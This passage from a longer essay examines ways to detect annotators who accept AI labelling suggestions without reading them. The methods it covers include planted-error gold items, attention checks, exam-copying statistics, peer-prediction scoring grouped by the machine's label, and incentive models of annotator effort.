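The pause is the most interesting pattern for anyone who relies on dwell time. These participants had doubts, and some asked sensible questions, such as how matches could matter without air, but the chatbot persuaded them. One said they had discussed a disagreement with it, "and it convinced me." A time limit would have classed these participants as careful, and they had been thinking about the answer.

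The link between pasting and errors is limited evidence of whether people noticed the errors. The score for the summary and the trip counts planted errors in the final answer, so a person who pastes more of the chatbot's text will usually have more of them. Someone who writes a short answer could score well by leaving things out, without noticing any errors.

Liu and colleagues did not test the five patterns on new people. They set some data aside but used it to choose which groups to keep. They kept a group only if the average scores in the two parts of the data were close and a statistical test found no significant difference between them. Small groups can pass such a test simply because they have too little data to detect a difference. The selection also left no unused data for measuring how often the patterns would correctly identify an over-reliant person. The researchers acknowledge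 that they have too little data for a predictive model and that time pressure or low motivation could produce the same behaviour.

Such a method would have much less data to use on most labelling screens. Accepting 533 on the emissions screen takes one click, with nothing to paste or edit, whether or not the annotator has checked the table. The early reading is probably the easiest pattern to look for there, since a tool can log whether the annotator scrolled to the Scope 3 row before clicking. But if the whole table fits on the screen, there is no scrolling to log, and an annotator who knows about the check can scroll without reading.

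## Gold items as a test of attention

Gold items, whose correct labels the project already knows, let a manager check whether annotators correct wrong suggestions without having an expert re-read the work. If the emissions screen proposes 869 and the annotator changes it to the correct value, 533, the annotator has almost certainly found the right cell. Such a correction is hard to fake, unlike scrolling to the right row. Labelling companies build gold items into their tools. Appen's *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow* describes a quiz that people must pass before they start, test questions during the work at an interval the project chooses, or both.

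### The displayed suggestion has to be wrong

Only a gold item with a wrong suggestion can expose someone who accepts everything, and a manager who picks gold items at random will mostly get items with right suggestions. If the machine is right 90% of the time, there is about a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) that ten random gold items contain no wrong suggestions, and someone who accepts everything then gets full marks. With a pass mark of 80%, this person passes about 93% of the time, because they can accept up to two wrong suggestions and still pass.

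Random gold items are even less useful when the model is more accurate. At 98% accuracy, a set of ten has an 82% chance of containing no wrong suggestions. To have a 95% chance of including at least one wrong suggestion, a manager needs 29 random items at 90% accuracy and 149 at 98%.

The remedy is to use gold items whose suggestions are known to be wrong. A manager can collect the machine's real mistakes by comparing its output with trusted labels, or plant mistakes by altering the suggestions on items that experts have labelled. *Gold Standards*, a guide from the labelling company Surge AI, offers a similar choice between turning an existing item into a gold item and writing a synthetic one.

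### Errors that people miss while trying

A conscientious annotator may miss every planted error if the errors are hard, just as an annotator who never looks will. On the emissions tables, people caught only 31% of the errors that depended on the task's definitions. Suppose a manager plants five errors of this kind, and an ordinary annotator has a 69% chance of missing each one independently. Then about 16% (0.69⁵) of ordinary annotators will miss all five despite trying to find them.

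The real share is probably higher, because someone who has misunderstood a definition tends to miss every error that depends on it. In the extreme case, where each person either knows the rule or doesn't, 69% would miss all five.

In the earlier team of 1,000 with 50 complete rubber-stampers, even a false-flag rate of 16% means the test flags about 149 of the other 950 people along with the 50, so three-quarters of the flags are false. A test with five misspelled numbers, which people caught 82% of the time, would produce far fewer false flags, because an ordinary annotator would miss all five only about twice in 10,000 tests.

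But a rule that flags only people who miss every planted error is too lenient on those who check some of the time. The table compares several rules, using the experiment's catch rates for planted errors. The first row assumes a machine that is right 90% of the time and the careful annotator from the earlier examples, who misses 20% of its errors and rejects 2% of its correct suggestions.

| Test and rule | Flagged: accepts everything unread | Flagged: accepts half unread | Flagged: checks every item |
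|---|---|---|---|
| Ten random gold items, fewer than eight right | 7% | 3% | 0.5% |
| Five misspelled numbers, all missed | 100% | 7% | 0.02% |
| Five misspelled numbers, three or more missed | 100% | 67% | 4% |
| Ten misspelled numbers, five or more missed | 100% | 82% | 2% |
| Five definition errors, all missed | 100% | 43% | 16% |

These figures probably slightly understate how well careful annotators do, since some participants who missed the misspelled number may not have looked at the table at all. The figures also depend on misses being independent.

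### What a useful gold item needs

The calculations suggest two requirements for gold items. The correct answer must be certain, because an annotator who disagrees with a doubtful answer key has done nothing wrong. The error should also be visible to any attentive annotator without special knowledge. A suggestion of 583 where the table has 533 meets both requirements. A number that is wrong only because of an accounting rule tests training, which a manager may also want to measure, but separately.

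A gold item also has to look like ordinary work. Surge AI describes gold items as "pretending to be unlabeled data points". If every planted error is an absurdly large number, an annotator can learn to stop only for absurd numbers and accept the rest unread. Planted errors should therefore resemble the machine's own errors, as they did in the emissions experiment.

The more obvious the error in a gold item is, the fairer the test, but the less it resembles the errors that a good model makes. Obvious errors identify people who don't look, but not those who only look for a matching number. It is therefore sensible to include some values from the wrong year or scope, which are errors that most people caught.

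Planted errors also affect the manager's other measures. If a machine is right 98% of the time and the manager plants five errors in every 100 items, annotators see an error rate of nearly 7% instead of 2%. The manager has to exclude the planted items when calculating acceptance rates, and restore the correct label wherever an annotator accepted a planted error.

### Instructed attention checks

A simpler test tells people what to answer, for instance "select the first option". Survey researchers call this an instructed response item or an instructed manipulation check. It needs no expert label, and the right answer is never in doubt.

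Labelling projects still use such checks. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study of posts about well-being, put three checks in every bundle of 30 posts and excluded a person's labels for the bundle if they failed two. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) had people label German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants. It used about ten checks per 100 items in its qualifying test and three per 100 in the main round.

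With only three checks, small differences in the rule matter. If a careful person passes each check 95% of the time, a rule that excludes people after two failures out of three wrongly excludes about 0.7% of them per bundle. An 80% pass mark requires passing all three checks and wrongly excludes 14%. The TikTok project used this pass mark in its qualifying test and excluded one annotator who passed two of the three checks.

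Another annotator in the same test passed the checks but agreed with the others only slightly more than chance on whether comments portrayed immigrants negatively (average kappa 0.13). The researchers excluded this person too. The annotator may have read the instructions and skimmed the comments, or read everything and held a different view. An instructed check can't distinguish the two, because it tests only whether someone reads the instruction.

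A gold item that tells annotators what to enter only tests whether they read the part of the screen where the instruction appears, which is a serious limitation for detecting rubber-stamping. Suppose the sentence on the emissions screen says "This is a check. Click Incorrect and enter 111." An annotator who reads that sentence every time but never looks at the table will pass. If the manager hides the instruction in the table instead, the item tests whether annotators look there, but it no longer resembles anything in a company report.

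Failing a check is also ambiguous. *Using Instructed Response Items as Attention Checks in Web Surveys* found that people who failed such items were more likely to rush, give the same answer repeatedly and contradict themselves, so failure tends to go with carelessness. But Silber, Roßmann and Gummer (2022), in *The Issue of Noncompliance in Attention Check Questions*, found that 61% of those who failed seemed to have done so deliberately. Some respondents considered the checks controlling or annoying, and more people passed when the researchers gave an understandable reason for the check. Deliberate failures probably make up a smaller share among paid annotators, who have more to lose by refusing.

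### Choosing gold items with a reward model

Items with a clear answer are hard to find in preference data, which companies use to train chatbots. Annotators pick the better of two responses to a prompt, and reasonable people often disagree. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find pairs with a clear answer automatically. Its mathematical model, in which annotators choose how much effort to make, implies that gold items should have highly certain answers and resemble the other items.

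The method uses a reward model, which is a model that gives each response a score for how much people would like it. If the two responses score r₁ and r₂, the estimated probability that people prefer the first is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

and the certainty of the pair is 2 × |p − ½|. Equal scores give a p of 0.5 and a certainty of zero. A lead of 2.2 points gives a p of 0.9 and a certainty of 0.8. The software calculates this for every pair and keeps the most certain ones as gold items.

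To check whether certainty was a good guide, the researchers compared a reward model's choices with the existing labels in six datasets. On the most certain tenth of pairs, the two agreed more than 90% of the time in most datasets. Two other reward models gave similar results. However, the labels in one dataset came from GPT-4, so agreement there shows only that two models had similar preferences.

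They then ran an experiment with 90 people on Prolific. Each person saw nine pairs of responses to risky requests, such as how to smuggle weapons across a border, and chose the safer response in each pair. Two of the nine pairs were gold items. For 45 people, these were the two pairs with the reward model's most confident predictions, with probabilities above 0.9999. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence that named the response to select. Everyone knew that a bonus worth half the base payment depended on an attention check that looked like the other questions.

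The researchers then compared accuracy on the other seven pairs:

| Kind of gold item | Accuracy of those who passed both | Accuracy of those who failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the reward model | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that real gold items are better than instructed ones at identifying good annotators. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. With seven pairs per person, one answer is worth 14 points, so the 4.1-point difference between the two gaps is less than a third of an answer. Even if half of each group had failed, which would make the comparison as precise as possible, the difference would have a standard error of about five points, so chance alone could easily produce it.

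Real gold items should also produce a larger gap even if they measure attention no better than instructed checks do. Choosing the safer of two responses takes judgment as well as attention, and people need the same judgment for the other seven pairs. Someone with unusual views about safety might fail a real gold item and be marked wrong on other pairs despite reading every word. An instructed check doesn't test that judgment, so it should predict accuracy less well.

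The instructed checks may also have been flawed. The on-screen instruction was to choose the safer response, but one of the two checks, as printed in the paper, required annotators to select advice on humiliating a former partner online. A conscientious annotator might have failed that check by choosing the safer response.

People who failed the real gold items still chose the expected response on 81% of the other pairs, compared with about 50% for random clicking, so most of them were evidently reading. Someone who clicked at random would pass both gold items a quarter of the time. With only two gold items per person, the test can't support a decision about any one annotator.

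Most importantly, nobody in this experiment saw a machine's suggestion. The results are some evidence about careless work in general, but the experiment didn't test whether gold items catch people who accept suggestions unread.

### Using a model to test reliance on models

Selecting gold items by a reward model's certainty has another problem when annotators see machine suggestions. The reward model is most certain about pairs that are easy for models. If the same model or a similar one supplies the suggestions, they will nearly always be right on those pairs, so an annotator who accepts every suggestion would pass nearly all the gold items.

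A manager can get around this by showing the opposite response as the suggestion, which plants an error whose correct answer is fairly certain. But the model would almost never make this error, so catching it shows that an annotator is paying attention, not that they would notice the model's real mistakes.

The answer key is another weak point, because the model that supplies it can be certain and wrong. If 95% of its answers are right, a set of ten gold items has a 40% chance of containing at least one wrong answer, and a reviewer who corrects that answer is marked as failing the item. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest having human experts filter the model's choices. Those experts should answer before they see the model's choice, or they may rubber-stamp it too.

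Their measure of accuracy has a milder form of the same problem. The researchers kept only ordinary pairs on which a reward model gave the dataset's preferred response a probability above 0.9, so "accuracy" in the experiment means agreeing with a label that the model also scored highly. The results provide little evidence about harder pairs, where careful people are most useful.

### How many gold items, and what they cost

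A widely repeated rule of thumb is to use about as many gold items as the square root of the number of items each person labels. It comes from Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, who studied people estimating quantities such as prices. Each person's estimates may run consistently high or low, and control items with known answers show by how much. If each person answers ℓ items, of which k are control items, the average squared error of the final estimates is proportional to

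(1 + 1/k) / (ℓ − k)

Using more control items reduces the numerator of the fraction, because they allow a better correction for each person's bias, but it also reduces the denominator, because fewer answers are left for the questions of interest. If each person gives 100 answers, the best number of control items is nine.

The rule gives poor guidance for catching rubber-stampers, because it minimises the error in the data rather than the risk of misjudging a person. With a machine that is right 90% of the time, nine or ten random gold items contain about one wrong suggestion on average. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler show that far fewer control items are enough if the software scores people partly by their agreement with one another. If each person gives 100 answers and there are 1,000 items in all, about three are enough. But people who copy the same suggestions also agree with one another, so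 using so few control items isn't safe here.

Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend a few tens of gold items, or up to a hundred, partly because annotators can more easily defeat a small set. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that workers may flag gold questions that keep coming back. It also considers showing gold items openly as feedback.

Gold items add to the cost of collecting judgments. For *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (2021), researchers paid people to judge the references behind statements in Wikidata, a collaborative database. Each task contained six references, two of them gold items, so a third of the paid judgments were tests. For each language, the researchers labelled 45 of the 385 references by hand to serve as gold items. At two per task, anyone who did more than 22 tasks would have to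 see some of them again.

Generating gold items with a program takes less work than writing them by hand. From one emissions table with trusted values, the program can make one version with a mistyped number, another with a value from the wrong year and a third with a value from the wrong scope. Each annotator should see only one of these versions, because an annotator who recognized the table would know it was a test.

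An expert can also inspect a random sample of finished work. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, recommend acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing that passes or rejects a whole batch according to the number of errors in a sample. The manager sets the acceptable risks of rejecting a good batch and of accepting a bad one, and software finds the smallest sample that satisfies both. This can take up to 50% fewer inspections than estimating the error rate with similar guarantees.

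Suppose the machine is right 90% of the time. An annotator who accepts everything leaves errors in 10% of the labels. One who catches eight errors in ten and never rejects a correct suggestion leaves errors in 2%. Suppose also that an expert wants to reject the first annotator's work at least 90% of the time and the second's at most 5% of the time. The expert must inspect 65 items from a large batch and reject the batch if more than three are wrong. Ten planted errors distinguish the two annotators better, but the inspected sample contains the machine's real errors in their real proportions and also shows whether annotators are rejecting correct suggestions.

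### When people disagree about the right answer

A project can give a preference question a clear right answer by making the other options absurd. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) collected preferences from people in five countries, with no outside standard of correctness. Its attention tests offered several responses, only one of which was about the prompt. For example, a request for a school science essay might come with one essay, a recipe, a joke and a passage about a Mediterranean cruise.

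Such a test is fair to people with unusual tastes, but annotators can pass it with only a glance and can recognize it as a test because it looks odd. The project also asked people to explain their choices in writing, had auditors rate the explanations, and removed more than 350 annotators who had failed multiple quality or performance checks.

A project can also accept a range of answers to a gold item. In *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether models favour their own output when they act as judges, three experts rated each gold item, and any rating between their lowest and highest counted as accurate. This avoids punishing reasonable disagreement, but where the experts differ widely, almost any answer passes, including a copied one. The study's separate attention checks used responses that the researchers had written to deserve low ratings. Annotators passed more than 97% of these checks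 in the final dataset, partly because the researchers had removed people who repeatedly failed.

People can reasonably disagree about a pair of responses even when the reward model scores it with confidence. In the Prolific experiment, one ordinary pair concerned a user who wanted to shame a political opponent in a debate. One response offered help by quoting the opponent's past words, the other by digging up little-known information. A careful reader could hesitate over which was safer, so a manager shouldn't use such a pair as a gold item, whatever its score.

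### A failed gold item as evidence against one person

A missed error is much stronger evidence of rubber-stamping than an accepted suggestion. Someone who never looks always misses a misspelled number, while an ordinary participant in the emissions experiment missed it 18% of the time, so a miss is about 5.6 times as likely from the person who never looks. That person also accepts every ordinary suggestion, but the careful annotator in the earlier example accepts 90.2% of them, so an acceptance is only 1.1 times as likely from the person who never looks.

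Likelihood ratios multiply over independent items, so if the machine is right 90% of the time, missing one misspelling is as strong evidence of rubber-stamping as about 17 acceptances in a row. If the machine is right 98% of the time, it is as strong as about 47. Missing an error that depends on a definition is weaker evidence, equal to less than four acceptances at 90% accuracy, because ordinary annotators often miss such errors.

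Dwell time has no comparable figure, because usual times depend on the screen, the item and the person. It is more useful for interpreting why someone accepted a planted error. Someone who accepts one after two seconds probably didn't look, while someone who takes a minute may have misread a rule, trusted the machine over their own reading, or left the screen open while doing something else.

Passing a gold item is weaker evidence of attention than failing one is of inattention. Catching one error shows that a person doesn't accept every suggestion unread, but someone who checks only half of the items will still catch about two in five misspelled numbers.

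A failed gold item also gives a manager a specific decision to ask about. The manager can show the annotator the table and ask why they accepted 869. The annotator may admit they didn't look, or may point to a footnote that the person who wrote the answer key missed.

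## Detecting copied suggestions when the right answers are unknown

Gold items cover only a few of the items an annotator labels, and someone has to establish the correct labels first. On the rest, a manager can compare annotators with one another. If two people working separately reject the suggestion on the same item, the most likely reason is that both looked at it and saw the same problem. People who accept every suggestion never share a rejection with anyone, and people who reject at random do so only by chance.

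### Copying in examinations

Examiners use similar reasoning to find students who copied from each other. Two students who know the material will share many right answers without copying, but they are much less likely to pick the same wrong option on many questions.

Levitt and Lin (2015), in *Catching Cheating Students*, examined a science midterm at a top American university where the professor suspected cheating. The exam had 50 questions with four options each. An average pair of students shared 2.34 wrong answers and about 31 right ones. Pairs who sat side by side shared 1.1 more wrong answers, an increase of about half, and 1.2 more right answers, an increase of only 4%.

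To judge individual pairs, Levitt and Lin used each student's marks to predict how likely that student was to choose each option. They multiplied two students' probabilities to get the chance of a match on each question, then added these chances to get the expected number of matches. Neighbours were 62 times as likely as a random pair to be among the 0.1% of pairs with the most unexpected matches on wrong answers.

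Friends who sit together might also study together and share wrong answers without copying. To test this, the researchers recorded where students chose to sit at the final exam, then moved everyone to random seats. Pairs who had chosen to sit together shared hardly more wrong answers than other pairs. The estimate is imprecise, but an excess as large as the midterm's is very unlikely. The professor had also reported 12 students to the dean, and four of them confessed before the university dropped the case under pressure from parents.

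Educational Testing Service, which has provided the SAT and GRE, also looks at wrong answers. Holland (1996) describes its measure, the K-index, in *Assessing Unusual Agreement Between the Incorrect Answers of Two Examinees* and finds that it tends to overstate the probability of an innocent match, which protects honest students. But Lewis and Thayer (1998) point out in *The Power of the K-Index (or PMIR) to Detect Copying* that the index can't detect copying from someone who made no mistakes and rarely detects copying from someone who made few. Copying from a very accurate machine is hard to detect for the same reason.

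Some indices also count matching right answers. Romero, Riascos and Jara (2014), in *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications*, prove that a high total of identical answers is the best evidence of copying if the chance of a match on each question is known. But their proof takes the total as given, so it doesn't show whether a rare wrong match should count for more than a common right one. They also warn that students with similar schooling give similar answers, and that an index can only flag suspected copying. In Colombia, if enough students in one room are flagged, everyone there retakes the exam under closer supervision.

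In labelling with suggestions, annotators copy from the machine rather than from each other. If two annotators give the same label and it differs from the machine's suggestion, the match is reassuring, because it is unlikely to be a coincidence and probably reflects the item itself. A shared wrong answer in an exam is also unlikely to be a coincidence, but it is suspicious because one student may have copied from the other.

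### Scoring agreement beyond the machine's label

Peer prediction is a family of methods that score people by how their answers relate to other people's, without an answer key. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, adapted one of these methods to detect annotators who copy from a language model. It works as follows:

1. Sort the items into groups by the machine's label, so that all the items it labelled "yes" are together.
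2. Take an item that the annotator labelled and pick a random peer who also labelled it. Add 1 if their labels agree.
3. Pick a different item from the same group that this peer labelled. Subtract 1 if the peer's label for that item agrees with the annotator's label for the original item.
4. Do this for all the annotator's items, average the results within each group, and combine the averages in proportion to the size of the groups.

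Suppose the machine says "yes" on 100 items and is wrong on 20 of them. Two careful annotators each independently catch 80% of the errors and never reject a right suggestion. They agree on all 80 items where the machine is right. On the other 20, they agree if both catch the error (64% of the time) or both miss it (4%), which adds 13.6 items on average. Their same-item agreement is therefore 0.936.

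Each of them says "yes" on 84% of the items and "no" on 16%. On two different items, they agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16², or 0.731. The score is the difference, about 0.20. Here is how other annotators would score against a careful peer:

| Annotator | Same-item agreement | Different-item agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks everything | 0.936 | 0.731 | 0.205 |
| Checks half, accepts the rest unread | 0.888 | 0.786 | 0.102 |
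| Accepts everything unread | 0.840 | 0.840 | 0 |
| Rejects 16% at random, unread | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0 |

The random rejecter and the careful annotator both accept 84% of suggestions, so an audit of acceptance rates would not tell them apart. The score can tell them apart because the random rejecter rejects the same items as the peer no more often than expected by chance.

With yes-or-no labels, and if the two annotators make their mistakes independently, the score within a group is

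2p(1 − p) × (1 − u₁ − o₁) × (1 − u₂ − o₂)

Here p is the suggestion accuracy, and u and o are each annotator's undercorrection and overcorrection rates. An annotator who accepts every suggestion has u = 1 and o = 0. One who rejects 16% of suggestions at random has u = 0.84 and o = 0.16. In both cases u + o = 1, so the score is zero.

An annotator's score depends as much on the peer's rates as on the annotator's own. If half of the peers accept everything, a careful annotator's expected score falls from 0.20 to 0.10, and if all of them do, it falls to zero. A low score is therefore hard to interpret on a team where rubber-stamping is common.

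### Why the method subtracts and groups

Without the subtraction, an annotator could score well by always giving the most common label. Suppose 5% of messages are toxic, and two careful annotators each misjudge one message in ten. They agree with each other on 82% of messages, but someone who always answers "not toxic" agrees with either of them on 86%. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) proves that with the subtraction, anyone whose answers don't depend on the items has an expected score of zero. The paper builds on a method by Dasgupta and Ghosh for yes-or-no questions.

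Subtraction alone doesn't detect people who copy a machine, because their answers vary with the items. Suppose the machine suggests "yes" on half of the items and "no" on the other half, and is wrong on 20% of each. Without grouping, two careful annotators like those above score 0.44 against each other, while two people who copy every label score 0.50. Within a group, every item has the same suggested label, so the copiers' score falls to zero.

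The method also needs adjusting for labels with an order, such as grades from one to five. In 325,523 grades that students on online courses gave one another, Shnayder and colleagues found that a grade of two often went with a peer's grade of three. Counting only exact matches would reward graders for merging neighbouring grades. The method therefore treats two labels as agreeing if they occur together on the same item more often than chance predicts. The manager can estimate this from the data.

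On the emissions screen, nearly every suggestion is a different number, so there is nothing to group. A manager could record each answer as "accepted" or "rejected" and put all the tables in one group, although Zhang and colleagues didn't test this. The corrected values would also be useful. Two people who reject 869 may have different reasons, but if both type 533 instead, they almost certainly read the same cell.

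### What the guarantees assume

Zhang and colleagues' theory treats items as interchangeable draws from one pool. It also assumes that the manager knows which pairs of labels count as agreement. Their strongest result is that no way of combining honest judgment with a machine's answers can beat honest work by more than a small margin. It needs two further conditions, both of which have to hold at least approximately:

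- Once the manager's machine label is known, the label that a cheater copied gives no more information about the right answer.
- Once the right answer and the manager's machine label are known, two cheaters' copied labels are unrelated.

These conditions are hard to meet because the annotators in the paper consult a model secretly, so the manager has to guess which model they used and generate labels with it. Even the same model can give different answers on different runs. When Zhang and colleagues tested five language models, the conditions generally failed, even when the manager and the cheaters used the same one.

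The case is easier when the labelling tool displays the suggestion, because the tool stores exactly what each annotator saw. The copied label therefore never varies within a group, and both conditions hold exactly. They can still fail if annotators also secretly consult another model. When annotators might be using any of several models, Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating a score with each model's labels and keeping the lowest.

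They also prove a weaker guarantee for what they call naive strategies, in which a person works honestly on some items and copies or guesses on the rest. Honest work scores highest as long as two honest people's answers share more information beyond the machine's label than two copiers' answers do, or than a copier's and an honest person's do. This covers most rubber-stampers, but not someone who works out an answer and then combines it with the machine's, for instance by saying "yes" if either answer is "yes". Few people trying to avoid work would do that.

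### Tests with simulated copiers

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two existing datasets of subjective judgments. In one, five crowdworkers had judged whether each of 3,459 social media comments was hateful, offensive or toxic. In the other, two ordinary annotators and two experts had compared 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers.

Nobody knew which of the original annotators had cheated, so the researchers treated them all as honest and replaced some with simulated cheaters. Some of these copied a language model's label on every item, some answered at random, and some nearly always gave the most common label. Each type made up at most 20% of the annotators.

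The measure of success was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen original annotator scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. A coin toss would give 0.5. These are the averages when the cheaters copied GPT-4:

| Task | Plain agreement with peers | With subtraction | With subtraction and grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
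| Toxic | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferred answer | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Grouping by GPT-4's labels added only one or two points on the first three tasks, but 15 on the fourth. With the other four models, the full method's average ranged from 0.78 to 0.93. An older method, which estimates the right answers and each person's error rates together, did better on the preference task with three of those models, scoring 0.97 against the full method's 0.93 with one of them. But the full method held up better when many cheaters copied the same model.

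An AUC of 0.85 is too low to justify accusing anyone. If honest and cheating annotators' scores both follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that flags 5% of honest people catches about 43% of the cheaters. In the earlier example of a team of 1,000 with 50 rubber-stampers, about 69% of the people flagged would be honest.

The real accuracy could be higher than in the tests, because some of the original annotators may have been cheating, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and a low score for a cheater would count as an error. It could also be lower, because the simulated copiers copied every label, and people who copy only half would be harder to find. The original annotators also saw no suggestions on screen, so the tests don't show how careful people score when a suggestion might influence them.

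### Too few shared items

The method needs at least two people to label the same item, which many projects avoid because it doubles the cost. A project can limit the expense by sending only some items to a second person. If it sends one in ten, an annotator who labels 1,000 items has 100 that count towards the score.

Whether that is enough depends on how often the machine errs. In the worked example, two careful annotators agree on rejecting 12.8% of the items. Over 20 shared items, there is about a 6% chance that they never reject the same one, which makes their score zero or negative. Over 100 items this almost never happens. But if the machine is right 98% of the time, the expected score for careful work falls from 0.20 to 0.025, and more than a quarter of careful pairs will have no rejection in common even over 100 items.

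### When careful people score low

Careful annotators can miss the same errors because they find the same wrong suggestions convincing. Suppose 12 of the 20 wrong suggestions are so plausible that everyone accepts them after reading the item, and careful annotators catch 80% of the other eight. Their score is 0.09, slightly lower than the score of the person in the first table who skipped half the items.

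Something like this could well happen on subjective tasks. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, suggestions swayed many people who were apparently paying attention, and peer scores would probably have understated their diligence.

People with an honest minority view can score even lower. Suppose the machine labels 100 comments "not offensive". Most annotators reject the same 16 labels, while a few people from a group that the comments mention reject 20 others. Compared with a majority peer, a minority annotator scores −0.06, below the zero that someone would get for accepting every label unread. If nine in ten peers belong to the majority, the minority annotator's average is still about −0.03. A manager who removed the lowest scorers would remove this person before the rubber-stampers.

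In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) use peer prediction to score language models. They call it unrealistic to assume that all participants share the same expectations about one another's answers, but prove that with a large and varied enough pool, answering honestly is still close to the best strategy. This result only concerns whether participants gain by answering dishonestly, and an honest person with unusual views can still get a low score.

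By contrast, people who make the same mistake can score well. On the emissions tables, most participants rejected the correct BlackBerry figure, and that agreement would have raised their scores. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge more generally that if models become much better than people, what people's answers have in common beyond the machine's label may no longer reflect the truth.

### Agreeing on what to reject

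Annotators can also match one another's rejections without doing the work, by all using the same shortcut. Suppose 16% of the comments are long, and two annotators reject the suggestion on every long comment, unread. They agree on every item, so they score 0.27 against each other, compared with 0.20 for two careful annotators. If length is unrelated to the machine's errors, they score zero against careful peers. The shortcut therefore scores higher than careful work once more than about 43% of the peers use it.

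Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, show that this weakness is general. People who grade essays, for example, can coordinate on length or formatting, which are visible at a glance. If a scoring rule uses only people's reports, and its designer doesn't know how honest judgments are distributed, it can't guarantee that honest work scores at least as well as such a shortcut. A displayed suggestion is another such shortcut, and grouping by the machine's label removes the advantage of copying it. The manager can also group by length or document type, but this only works for shortcuts the manager has thought of.

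This can happen without annotators conspiring. Several people might separately notice that the machine does badly on poor scans and start rejecting every suggestion on a scan. Borderline items create a milder temptation. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) shows that when people have to reduce a graded impression to one of two labels, those near the dividing line may do better by misreporting.

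As a remedy, Gao and colleagues propose comparing a random share of each person's answers with those of a trusted evaluator, and paying a fixed amount for the rest. An annotator's best choice then doesn't depend on what anyone else does. Surprisingly, they prove that this scheme needs fewer trusted checks than one that also uses peer scores, at least for all the suitable peer-scoring methods they knew of. On a labelling project, the trusted checks could be gold items, or items that an expert labels without seeing the suggestion.

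These results concern people who know how the scoring works and want to earn as much as they can. If a manager uses peer scores only to decide whose work an expert should re-read, annotators have less to gain from coordinating, and a careful annotator with a low score loses nothing once the expert has read the items.

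## How annotators respond to being monitored

Annotators who know what a manager is measuring can change how they work, and this may improve the labels or only the measurements. Most of the calculations so far have left out this possibility. They assume that each annotator checks a fixed share of items, such as all, half or none, and that the manager is trying to find out which.

### The least effort that passes the test

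Economists study this problem with a principal-agent model, in which an employer pays a worker whose effort the employer can't see. Liu, Cai and colleagues based their work on gold items on a model of this kind:

1. The company sets a base payment, a bonus and a pass mark.
2. The annotator, who knows the rules, chooses how much effort to make. More effort gives better labels but is tiring.
3. The company checks n labels against known answers and estimates the annotator's effort from the results.
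4. The annotator gets the bonus if the estimate reaches the pass mark.

The annotator's best response is to keep adding effort until a little more of it costs more than the extra chance of a bonus is worth. Suppose a manager plants wrong suggestions and pays $10 to anyone who catches at least 80% of them. Suppose also that each percentage point in the catch rate takes effort that the annotator values at 10 cents (all invented). If there are only 25 planted errors, someone who catches 80% on average will lose the bonus through bad luck almost 40% of the time. It therefore pays to be more careful than the pass mark requires, up to a catch rate of about 91%. With more planted errors, luck matters less and the annotator can afford a smaller safety margin:

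| Planted errors | Catch rate that pays best | Chance of failing at that rate | Chance of failing for someone who always catches 91% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 91% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 87% | 1.2% | 0.02% |
| 400 | 85% | 0.6% | Less than one in a billion |
| 1,600 | 83% | 0.3% | Practically zero |

The last column assumes fixed effort, as in standard statistical testing, and the chance of a wrong result falls exponentially as n grows. The values in the third column fall much more slowly, because the annotator takes advantage of the more precise test to put in less effort.

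Liu, Cai and colleagues work out the size of the safety margin. In the simplest case, scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 per item. If θ is the annotator's effort, τ the pass mark, W the value of the bonus and c the cost of a little more effort, then

θ − τ = √( log(nW² / 2πc²) / n )

As n grows, the denominator shrinks the margin faster than the logarithm widens it, so effort falls towards the pass mark. The bonus has little influence because it appears only inside the logarithm. With 100 planted errors, doubling the bonus to $20 would raise the best catch rate by only about one percentage point.

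A company can prevent the drift by moving the pass mark closer to the effort it wants. With 400 planted errors, a mark of about 87% would keep the annotator in the example at 91%. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that even under the best pass-or-fail scheme that holds effort at the desired level, the variance of the result shrinks only on the order of 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checks. When nearly everyone passes, this variance is about equal to the chance of failing. Quadrupling the checks therefore only roughly halves the chance that an annotator who works as hard as the company wants will fail through bad luck. Annotators who dislike risk want higher pay if bad luck can cost them a bonus, so the company pays for some of that risk too.

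If the company pays in proportion to the score instead, its loss from not being able to see effort shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n, so four times as many checks cut the loss to a quarter. But without a pass mark, the company has less control over how much effort an annotator makes.

### Cheaper ways to satisfy a rule

In the model, annotators can raise their score only by labelling better, whereas they can change their acceptance rates and dwell times without doing so. The responses to each measure described below are inferred from these incentives, not observed, so they are only what annotators might do.

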